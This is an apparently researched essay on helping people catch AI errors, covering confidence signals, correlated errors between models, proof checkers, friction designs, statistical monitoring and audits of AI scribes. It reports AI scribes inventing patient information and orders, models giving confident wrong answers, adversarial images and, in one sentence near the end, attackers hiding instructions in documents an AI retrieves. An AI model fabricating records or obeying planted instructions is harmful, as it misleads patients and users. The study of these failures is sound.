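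A system's stated confidence can help people find errors only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A system that is right 88.5% of the time and states 88.5% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Where a confidence level comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence level from a language model is to ask for one. This worked badly in the first results from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions released in early 2025, where models often stated high confidence in wrong answers. The exam included only questions that leading models had failed, though, which makes any model look overconfident. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues improved models' calibration, with no loss of accuracy, by training them with rewards for accurate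 confidence levels as well as correct answers.

Another method is to ask the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who saw only one of these answers would have had no particular reason to doubt it, but comparing all three would have shown that at least two were false.

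In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called *semantic entropy*. They sampled several answers to a question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated how widely the answers were spread across the groups. Given one right and one wrong answer, the measure picked out the wrong one about 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It can't detect mistakes that a model makes every time. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, but the correct answer is 1.

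Developers can also use signals from inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible answer. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people did, so the models contained useful information that never reached their users. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes internal signals as promising but too dependent on the model and task to serve as a general warning. This is a judgement about existing research, and the paper reports no new experiment.

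Rosenbacke and colleagues also claim that language models have nothing comparable to the hesitation and doubt that people use to regulate their thinking. This is hard to reconcile with Gemini 4 Carbon's results. It declined or gave partial answers to more than a third of the questions and was rarely wrong on the rest. The model may only have learned which kinds of question to avoid, but that hardly matters to a user as long as it declines mostly when it would have been wrong.

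### Confident errors

Using confidence levels removes many errors, but the five that remain under the strictest rule in the example are the worst ones for a user. The system gives each of them 99% confidence, so anyone who has learned to rely on its confidence will believe them.

The altered pictures that worry Wheeler can produce errors of this kind. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed a network a picture of a panda, which it identified correctly with 57.7% confidence. After they changed the picture too slightly for a person to see, the network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. If EarSpeak worked like this network and its wearer trusted only reports with confidence above 90%, she would ignore the correct report and accept the false one.

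Language models can be confidently wrong without anyone trying to fool them. They may repeat a common mistake from their training text, and are then likely to make it again on every new attempt. They also accept false assumptions in questions. BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that sound sensible but make no sense, such as how a software team's switch from tabs to spaces will affect customer retention. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that in April GPT-5.5 challenged about 45% of them, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more computation before answering, challenged only about 35%.

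A system's statement of its own confidence can be useful evidence even when the system's reliability is in doubt, if tests show that low confidence goes with errors. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and it marks 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones as uncertain. A mark then raises the chance of an error from 5% to about 39%. This makes the mark a good undercutting defeater, and it applies to one answer rather than to everything the system produces. The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, as is the absence of suspicion in a user.

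A system's admission of failure also gives its owner a reason to investigate, whether or not the admission is accurate. Naeem and Hauser mention C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot that often tells people it isn't working properly. Either the robot is right and it is faulty, or it is wrong and something must be faulty for it to give a false report about itself. A report that everything is fine is less useful, since a broken robot might produce it too.

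To meet Naeem and Hauser's condition, the signal has to keep working when the system gets worse. A fault that makes EarSpeak miss tables could leave its confidence levels as high as before, falsely reassuring the wearer. Developers could test for this by degrading the system, for instance by smearing the camera lens, and checking whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy. They could also add a sensor that detects dirt on the lens and does not depend on the part of the system that identifies objects.

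### How users respond to the signals

Even an accurate signal is useless if people ignore it. The warning that chatbot companies display most often is general. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. Another intervention they review made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific AI-generated falsehoods influenced them as much as before. One would expect this if a general warning gives the same reason to doubt every answer. More specific information seems to work better. People who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail got better at detecting its errors in all three of the tasks researchers tried.

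An AI system can also help by expressing uncertainty in its answer, but the wording matters. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. This may be because "it's not clear" sounds like a fact about medicine, while "I'm not sure" casts doubt on the source.

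In that experiment, the researchers chose where the doubtful phrases appeared. A real system would have to attach them to the answers that are likely to be wrong, and a chatbot that hedged everything would just give another general warning. Blanchard and colleagues report that when researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, people's confidence in the answers came closer to the model's actual accuracy. They also discuss highlighting the words a model is least confident about. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues tested colour-coded highlighting with people who used an AI search tool to compare cars, and those who saw it spotted incorrect information much more often.

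Explanations are a less helpful signal than they appear, because they can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader any way to test it. In 2025 Kim and colleagues reported an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on both a chatbot's correct answers and its incorrect ones. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rated answers with explanations more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions.

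People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that sources and contradictions help because they give readers something to check or notice. He finds the same pattern in earlier research on AI systems other than chatbots. Showing people how much each feature of a case had influenced the AI's recommendation made them accept more recommendations, right or wrong. Explanations that presented similar examples improved people's decisions, and people and AI together did better than either alone.

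Sources protect readers only if the readers open them, and Yazan and colleagues found that many people never do. On HalluHard's research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's share of wrong references from 38.6% to 7%, but the cited source still didn't support 29.5% of claims, down from 83.9%. A false claim may therefore come with a real source, which could reassure a reader who doesn't look at it.

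Designers can signal that a model may be wrong by showing users more than one of its answers to the same question. Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 252 people, who read one, two or three AI-generated passages on the same subject. When the passages disagreed, people thought less of the AI's abilities and understood the information better. Two passages worked better than three, perhaps because comparing three is harder. Disagreements should become rarer as models improve, and they don't appear when a model repeats the same mistake in every passage.

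### Asking a second model

A user who doubts one chatbot's answer can ask another the same question. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong and the user has a reason to check. Agreement is good evidence that both are right only if the chatbots don't tend to make the same mistakes.

Several studies have found that different models make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. All 37 were wrong on 160 of the questions. If each model had picked a wrong option at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions every model chose the same wrong answer.

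*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. Related models usually chose the same wrong option, but so did a pair from Google and the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. That pair agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong. As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of the ones that remain.

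The same problem appeared in October 2026 in a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user would have had no way to know which model to believe. The vote included weaker models, and it might still help a user who didn't know which model was best. Multiple-choice tests also give every model the same tempting wrong answers, which may make their errors look more alike than they would be in open conversation.

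A hypothetical example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two models each answer 5% of four-option questions incorrectly. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong options at random, both would give the same wrong answer to fewer than one question in 1,000. Now suppose the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong and, when it does, picks the same wrong option 87% of the time. Both would then give the same wrong answer to about 22 questions in 1,000. The second model would still disagree with the first on 28 of the first model's 50 errors, so disagreement would be a useful warning. But a user who treated agreement as proof would accept the other 22 errors with more confidence.

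Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term *false confirmation* for cases where a user's intuition and a model's output are both wrong, but the user takes the match between them as support. Models learn from what people write, so popular misconceptions are likely to produce many such matches.

A second model may do better if it has different information from the first. For example, a model that compares an AI scribe's note with the recording of the consultation only has to find lines that the recording doesn't support, which doesn't require working out which drug the doctor should have prescribed. It could make the same mistake as the scribe in transcribing a word, but it would be less likely to repeat an error that the scribe introduced while summarising.

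### Checking proofs by machine

Mathematics offers a check that doesn't share a language model's misconceptions. In a *formal proof*, every statement and step is written in a precise language that a computer can process. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. The checker is a good example of a system that fails conspicuously, because it rejects the whole proof if one step fails.

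This can make it reasonable to accept a result from an AI that often makes mistakes. Suppose only one in ten of its attempted proofs is correct. A user who runs them all through the checker can discard the incorrect ones without understanding any of them. Asking the AI for proofs and keeping only those that pass is a reliable method, even though the AI is unreliable. Amna's way of using EarSpeak was similarly more reliable than EarSpeak itself.

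The checker establishes only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to make sure that the statement means what the mathematician thinks it means. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negatives. A theorem that involves subtraction may therefore mean something different from the textbook sentence it resembles. An AI that translates a conjecture into Lean could get the translation wrong and then correctly prove the wrong statement. Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it takes a person who knows the subject.

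Turning ordinary mathematics into formal proofs also takes effort, and much AI-written mathematics still has no formal proof. When OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, machines had verified only some. Readers of the others have to check the arguments themselves or wait for experts to do so, and a subtle gap in a long proof can look like a routine step.

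Most of what people ask AI tools can't be checked this way. Programmers can run tests on AI-written code, though these catch only the errors they cover. But no proof checker could have caught the match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, because whether it took place in November 2023 can't be deduced from a set of axioms.

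## Interfaces that make users stop and think

When no machine can verify an AI's output, the user is often the only person who can check it. Designers can encourage checking by changing what users have to do before they see or accept an output. Researchers use the term *cognitive forcing* for such designs that push people to reason about a case for themselves. *Friction* is a broader term for anything that deliberately makes an interface slower or harder to use.

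The best-known design makes users answer before they see the AI's answer. A doctor who has written down "pneumonia" will notice if the AI then suggests heart failure, but one who sees the suggestion first may never form an opinion that conflicts with it. Delaying the AI's answer could work similarly, because people may start guessing while they wait. Showing the output only on request gives users a chance to think before they ask. If the AI gives a partial answer, users have to work out the rest and may find that the answer doesn't make sense. Requiring users to verify the output can send them back to the source material. If the AI asks questions instead of making recommendations, users have to reach their own conclusion.

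These interfaces help only if the user knows, or can find, something that conflicts with the error. If Faiza had to guess how deep-sea creatures get their energy before she read the chatbot's answer, she would notice that the answer differed from her guess, but she would also have good reason to abandon the guess.

### Answering first, waiting and asking

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained why, but it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. People saw the suggestion immediately in the ordinary versions, but in the forcing versions they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it, depending on the design.

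When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary interfaces and 48% with the forcing ones. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

The researchers did not measure underreliance, but their averages suggest that it rose a little. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since forcing helped them when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those questions was roughly 67% with forcing and 72% without, as calculated from the published averages.

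People rated the forcing versions as more complex, though they were not significantly less willing to use them. Those who said they would like to frequently use a system tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, so a designer who relied on user ratings could easily choose the more dangerous interface.

Forcing users to think doesn't always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy demanding thought.

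### Leaving the last step to the user

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo and colleagues gave 397 people logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate quantities, such as the number of chickpeas. Everyone answered alone and then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had selected so that half of it was bad. One group saw plain advice with an explanation. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's least certain words highlighted. A fourth group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, leaving them to work it out.

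The results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer, were as follows.

| Form of the advice | Bad advice followed | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left implicit | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implicit answers clearly reduced overreliance. Underreliance seemed to rise, but the increases could have been due to chance. The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice.

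The estimation task showed a clearer tradeoff. When the researchers left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored good advice rose from 9% to 33%. Without the calculation, people also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. All three changes made people rate the advice as less helpful, and none significantly improved the accuracy of their final answers in either task.

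Whether an implicit answer helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the logic task, it reduced overreliance by 19 percentage points and seemed to increase underreliance by 8. Let *w* be the share of disagreements between user and AI in which the AI is wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the design would do more good than harm only if

19 × *w* > 8 × (1 − *w*),

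which means that *w* has to be above about 30%. In the earlier example of a doctor and a more accurate AI, the AI was wrong in only 16% of their disagreements. Leaving its answers implicit would then do more harm than good. If following bad advice were five times as bad as rejecting good advice, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the same design would be worth using.

Partial answers can also give users fewer steps to check, and so fewer chances to find an error. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw complete solutions.

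### Trials from 2026

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested required verification steps on longer pieces of work. The 214 participants assessed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group clicked "Proceed" before giving their final assessment. The other groups first had to identify an assumption behind a step of the AI's plan, consider what would happen if its most important step failed, or do both.

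People who identified assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and people who considered failures accepted them most often. But neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". Differences in underreliance could also have been due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, identifying assumptions was associated with less accurate assessments. The adjusted analysis also reversed the raw finding that people were worse at judging drafts with errors, which may indicate a coding mistake. Either way, the trial provides no good evidence that the questions helped people catch errors.

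In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led some who had skipped the AI's plan to go back to it, and led many to reopen the source documents. Participants in the main trial rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, although the combination did not measurably improve their judgement. Overall workload was similar in all the groups.

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a more flexible form of answering first. People wrote an essay about the four-day working week. Some had an ordinary chatbot from the start, while others had a tutoring chatbot that wrote text for them only after they had stated a position and given an argument for it. Everyone then judged, without help, eight AI-written passages, half of which misreported evidence or drew unjustified conclusions.

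The delayed group spent longer writing than the group with the ordinary chatbot (28.0 minutes against 23.3) but less time judging the passages (17.4 minutes against 22.2), so their total times were almost identical. The delayed group reported more effort but no more frustration or disruption. Judging from the published figures, though, each group found only about 49% of the flawed passages. The delayed group was better at classifying the flaws it found, but the share of flaws it both found and classified correctly was not significantly higher.

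People judged the passages later and without AI, so the experiment shows what they had learned from writing the essay, not whether the design would stop them from accepting errors while they wrote. The results also don't separate underreliance from overreliance. Su and colleagues recruited another group whose chatbot began writing text after a similar delay, regardless of what the participants had written by then. This group found and correctly classified about as many flaws as those who had to make an argument first, but took nearly three minutes longer. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited this group separately and a timer fault prevented 14 of its members from getting the feature.

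Other designs take much more time. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs with six unusual versions of a chatbot. The task took an average of 3.15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot, about 6.6 minutes with one that required prompts of at least 20 words and gave short replies, and about 6.1 minutes with one that only asked questions. On average, all six versions took longer than writing without AI, and all six increased frustration.

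People remembered much more of what they had written with the questioning chatbot than with the ordinary one, which might help them spot mistakes in their writing later. But Chen and Gero did not test whether anyone caught AI errors, so their study provides more evidence about the drawbacks of friction than about its benefits. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment that offers some support for questions, in which people showed better judgement when an assessment was phrased as a question than when it came with a causal explanation.

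### When a check is worth the trouble

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that explains overreliance as a result of weighing costs and benefits. The earlier example of a one-minute check assumed that the check always finds the error. Without that assumption, a check is worthwhile if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of the check.

Here are two tasks with invented numbers. In one, a doctor compares a drug name in an AI-written note with her own memory of the consultation. In the other, an office worker checks the meeting time in an AI-written email to colleagues.

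| Task | Chance of an error | Chance of finding it | Harm avoided | Expected benefit | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug in a patient's record | 2% | 50% | £2,000 | £20.00 | £2.00 |
| Meeting time in an email | 10% | 80% | £5 | £0.40 | £0.50 |

Errors in the email are five times as common and easier to find, but only the drug is worth checking. A tool's error rate alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether users should check it.

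A check that rarely finds hidden errors may not be worthwhile even when the stakes are high. Suppose another doctor reads the note a year later and can judge only whether the drug seems plausible. If this check catches one error in 50, its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.02 × £2,000 = £0.80, which is less than it costs. Forcing this doctor to pause would achieve little. A link from the drug's name to the right moment in a recording of the consultation would help more, because the doctor could quickly check the drug against what was said. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, features that made checking easier had some of the more reliable effects.

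The rule leaves out the correct outputs that people reject after a check. The trial by Bo and colleagues suggests that these rejections can cancel the benefit of checking. The rule also assumes that the user counts harm to everyone. A check takes a doctor's time, but the patient suffers most of the harm if the doctor skips it, so a hospital might reasonably require checks that a busy doctor would skip.

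### Why constant interruption stops working

If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, a user who has to check every output and catches half the errors will make about 200 checks for each error found. People tend to respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*, so even a good check can become a formality.

Bo and colleagues' reminder to verify worked in the logic task, but participants typically finished the whole experiment in under ten minutes. The researchers warn that people who see the same reminder for months may learn to ignore it.

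Evidence from other software supports the concern that people heed warnings less as they get used to them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in prescribing systems. Many of these alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often sensible, but the habit can carry over to alerts that matter. In a three-week field experiment reported in 2018 by Anthony Vance and colleagues, people heeded warnings about phone apps less often over time. The decline was smaller when the appearance of the warnings kept changing.

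A step that requires action is harder to ignore than a warning, but people find ways around it. When Chen and Gero required long prompts, one participant padded them with strings of repeated letters and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. Someone who must give their own answer before seeing the AI's could similarly type the first thing that comes to mind.

Some users may also resist friction from the start. *Drag or Traction* (2026) describes a designer who trusted AI too readily and saw friction only as wasted effort. Another designer tolerated it until the last part of the session, then gave up. These are two cases from a low-stakes creative task, but they suggest the people who most need to stop and think may be the least willing to do it.

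### Interrupting only when it matters

Designers could reduce habituation by interrupting users less often. *When Direct Manipulation Becomes a Guess* (2026) recommends more friction when the AI is uncertain, when the consequences are serious, and when users can't easily undo the result. It offers this as a proposal for debate and leaves open how much friction each situation needs.

The earlier example of a well-calibrated system shows what such a design could achieve. The system was 99% confident in 500 of its 1,000 answers (5 errors), 90% confident in 300 (30 errors) and 60% confident in 200 (80 errors). Suppose one answer in ten is high-stakes at every confidence level.

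| When the user has to check | Checks | Errors covered | High-stakes errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5 |
| When confidence is below 90% | 200 | 80 | 8 |
| When the stakes are high | 100 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| In either case | 280 | 83.5 | 11.5 |

Interrupting users only when the AI system's confidence is low covers about 70% of the errors with a fifth of the checks. Of the answers users check, 40% are wrong, compared with 11.5% if they check everything. But this approach misses every error the system makes with high confidence, and users who have learned to expect interruptions for doubtful answers may assume that an answer without one is right.

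Using the stakes as a second trigger would cover the confident errors that could do the most harm. But someone would have to decide in advance which outputs are high-stakes, and that isn't always obvious. A system might make a doctor pause at every drug name, but it would probably have treated a claim about Maccabi Tel Aviv's last match in the UK as low-stakes.

Buçinca and colleagues provide a little evidence on selective cues. One of their ordinary versions showed the AI's confidence only when the AI was uncertain, and people did not do significantly better with it than with an explanation alone. But this version did not require them to do anything. A proper test would compare selective interruptions with constant ones over weeks or months, and would include some cases where the system was confident but wrong.

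### Wheeler's sweet spot and the two defaults

Wheeler hopes for a "sweet spot" where users can assess a tool without losing their flow. Su and colleagues' design came close to preserving that flow, since it added no time overall and people did not find it more disruptive, but it did not help them find more flaws. The forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested helped people resist wrong suggestions, though people still followed almost half of them.

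The reminder in the logic task is the best candidate for a sweet spot. It took little extra time, and people seemed to make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But it didn't significantly improve the balance in the estimation task, so the sweet spot, if there is one, probably differs from task to task. In the wider evidence, Raees and Papangelis counted seven experiments in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made it worse, and six with no explicit effect.

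These trials also can't show whether an interruption would help someone who had stopped noticing a tool after long practice, because the participants used unfamiliar interfaces for about an hour at most and knew they were working with AI.

With that limitation, the trials give some guidance on which default designers should adopt. Wheeler would keep AI noticeable if it may classify the world in harmfully different ways, unless there is reason to think it safe. Naeem and Hauser would allow seamless use unless subtle errors are common. For low-stakes tasks and good tools, the evidence favours Naeem and Hauser's default. Friction takes time and can lead people to reject correct outputs, and these drawbacks grow relative to the benefit as the tool improves.

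Wheeler's caution makes more sense when errors could do serious harm. Naeem and Hauser's exception depends on how many subtle errors a tool makes, but in the drug-name example, an error rate of only 2% justified a check. Their default would be safer if the exception also covered rare errors with serious consequences. Even then, designers should interrupt users only if the users have a reasonable chance of finding the error.

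The two defaults differ most for a new tool whose error rate nobody knows. It seems reasonable to follow Wheeler if a mistake could injure someone, and Naeem and Hauser if it would only waste a few minutes. But designers can't keep guessing at the error rate, and users won't report errors they can't see.

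## Records, audits and rules that catch what individuals miss

Learning a tool's error rate requires comparing a sample of its outputs with the truth, which individual users rarely do. A doctor usually reads over an AI-written note and judges whether it seems right. Comparing the note with a recording of the consultation would show whether it is accurate, but that takes much longer. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, even a user who makes such comparisons would have to check 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A user who checks one output in ten would have to use the tool about 3,000 times.

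### How long a change goes unnoticed

Naeem and Hauser ask whether users would notice if a process stopped being reliable. Suppose an update may have raised a tool's error rate from 1% to 5%. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that can decide between two such rates with few checks on average. The checker keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each error adds the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, because an error is five times as likely at the higher rate. Each correct output subtracts about 0.041, because it is slightly more likely at the lower rate. The checker concludes that the tool has got worse if the score reaches 2.94, and that it hasn't if the score falls to −2.94. These limits keep the chance of a wrong conclusion at about 5%, whether or not the tool has got worse. Two errors in the first eight checks are enough to conclude that it has,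 but concluding that it hasn't takes at least 72 checks.

When the error rate really has risen, Wald's approximation for the average number of checks is the average final score divided by the average gain per check:

(0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94) ÷ (0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041) ≈ 64.

If people check one use in ten, they will have made 64 checks after about 640 uses. By then the tool will have produced about 32 wrong outputs, and they will have checked only about three of them.

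An organisation can shorten the wait by pooling its users' checks. The table compares one doctor who uses a tool 20 times a day with a hospital that has 100 such doctors.

| Who checks | Share of outputs checked | Average time to the alarm | Wrong outputs by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 1 in 10 | 32 working days | 32 |
| 100 doctors together | 1 in 10 | About a third of a day | 32 |
| 100 doctors together | 1 in 100 | About 3 days | 320 |
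| 100 doctors together | All | Minutes | 3 |

Pooling saves time and spreads the work, since 64 checks come to less than one per doctor. But it doesn't reduce the number of wrong outputs before the alarm, which depends only on the share of outputs that people check. So it makes sense to check nearly everything just after an update and to cut back once the new version has a track record. Releasing the update to a few users first would also limit the damage.

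Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but a tool can get worse at any time. For continuous monitoring, organisations can use a variant that E. S. Page published in 1954, in which the score never falls below zero. This prevents a year of good results from masking a sudden decline. However, the variant will eventually produce false alarms even if nothing changes.

Both methods assume that the checker recognises every error. If checkers catch only half of them, a tool that is wrong 5% of the time will appear to be wrong 2.5% of the time. At that rate, the gains and losses in Wald's score nearly cancel out, so the test is about as likely to pass the tool as to flag it. Hospitals that ask busy doctors whether a note looks right may get results little better than this. They would do better to check fewer notes and compare each one with a recording.

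Averages can also hide a serious fault that affects few people. Suppose an update leaves a scribe's error rate at 1% for most patients but raises it to 50% for the 2% who speak with a particular accent. The overall rate rises only to about 2%, and the tool would probably pass Wald's test. To find the fault, someone would have to think to check those patients separately.

### Two hospital systems and what checking found

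Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the committee responsible for clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off the hospital's sepsis alerts in April 2020. The program behind the alerts had learned how fever and other signs relate to bacterial sepsis. The COVID-19 pandemic changed that relation, and the program began to raise false alerts.

Nobody had updated the program, so on a fixed set of old cases with known answers it would have scored as well in April 2020 as before. Such a test set is good for comparing two versions of a tool, because the cases stay the same. Random samples of current work are slower to collect, but they can reveal a change in the patients as well as a change in the tool. These failures were false alarms, which clinicians could notice. If the program had missed more cases instead, the committee would have needed records of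 which patients later developed sepsis to detect that.

Ontario's experience with AI scribes shows that testing doesn't help much if buyers give the results little weight. All 20 scribes in the province's tests had at least one problem, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* adds that nine invented patient information. CP24 (2026) reports that scribes added referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Yet the province had approved all 20 vendors. Note accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario could count for up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*.

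The tests used only two simulated consultations, which is enough to show that a scribe can fail but too few to show how often. A scribe that made a mistake in one out of five consultations would have a 64% chance of making none in the two tests. The results also apply only to the versions in use up to the summer of 2025, and the C.D. Howe Institute notes that accuracy can change as vendors alter their systems. The province would need to repeat the tests with many more consultations to know how good its scribes are now.

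### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people who use an AI tool will never see an audit of it. They might still reason that if the tool had a serious fault, somebody would have found it and they would have heard about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this common kind of reasoning in his 2011 paper "If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now". For example, a commuter who hasn't heard that a bridge has collapsed assumes it is still standing, and Goldberg thinks such a belief can be justified.

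For this to work, a person or institution must regularly report on the matter and be good at finding out and publishing what happens. Enough time must have passed for the news to come out. The person drawing the conclusion must be someone the news would have reached, and must have heard nothing. The commuter easily meets these conditions, because a fallen bridge is hard to overlook and local news covers it within the hour.

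How much a user can learn from hearing of no faults in a tool depends heavily on how likely somebody is to find them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a tool has a serious fault. If it does, there is an 80% chance that somebody finds it, a 90% chance that the finder makes it public and a 70% chance that the news reaches a given user. She would then have about a 50% chance of hearing about the fault. If she has heard nothing, and nobody spreads false reports, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 5%. If the errors are hidden and the chance that somebody finds the fault is only 10%, hearing nothing lowers the chance of a fault only to 9.4%.

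A long period without reported errors in last year's version of a chatbot is only weak evidence that the version that replaced it last week is reliable.

Goldberg's reasoning can also fail when everyone uses it. If each doctor in a hospital assumes that the others would have reported a faulty scribe, none of them may check it, and there will be no reports whether it works or not. It is safe to rely on a lack of reports only if some people look for faults even when no one else has reported any. In practice, this probably means assigning people to check.

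People who find an error also need a reason to report it. A doctor who reports a false line in a patient's record may be admitting that she signed the note without reading it properly. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976 to address a similar problem in aviation. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the regulator. Hospitals could offer doctors comparable protection for errors in AI-written notes, and make it easier for patients to read and correct those notes. A patient found the false claim about psychedelic mushrooms in the Australian letter because she knew what she had and hadn't taken.

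### Naeem and Hauser's proposals

Several policies that Naeem and Hauser recommend would make AI users less dependent on their own vigilance. Disclosure of models and training data would help outside experts look for faults, but a hospital most needs to know how often the tool is wrong on patients like its own, and disclosure wouldn't show that. Companies could help customers more by publishing error rates for particular tasks, known types of failure and a dated record of every change to the system. Disclosure also lets attackers study a model for weaknesses, so there is a case for giving the most sensitive material only to independent auditors.

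There is little evidence so far that the second proposal, public education about AI, helps people catch particular errors. But it might make more people willing to report odd outputs, which would be valuable even if each person caught very few.

The proposal to reserve expert systems for experts has limits in law. Even a lawyer who knows the field well may know nothing that contradicts an invented case in a brief, since nobody remembers every decided case. The habit of looking cases up protects the lawyer, and it requires a legal database more than expertise.

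Naeem and Hauser want laws against altering road signs, and compare them to the existing laws against removing signs. A driver who sees no stop sign may responsibly believe that it is safe to drive on, even though somebody could have removed the sign, because the existing laws make this rare.

A law against changes that mislead only an AI would be harder to enforce, because police may also miss changes too small for drivers to notice. Road authorities might have to inspect signs with the same kinds of AI that cars use. The proposal also deals only with tampering, so it would not cover an AI scribe that writes down the wrong drug during an ordinary consultation. For chatbots with web search, the environment is the web, which no authority can inspect as it might inspect road signs. Kasneci and Kasneci describe attackers who hide instructions to the AI in documents it will retrieve, and they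 worry that AI-written falsehoods will pollute the sources that later systems and their human overseers depend on.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 4 applies to organisations that supply AI systems of any kind or use them professionally. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and organisations must now only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers explained that strict duties would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

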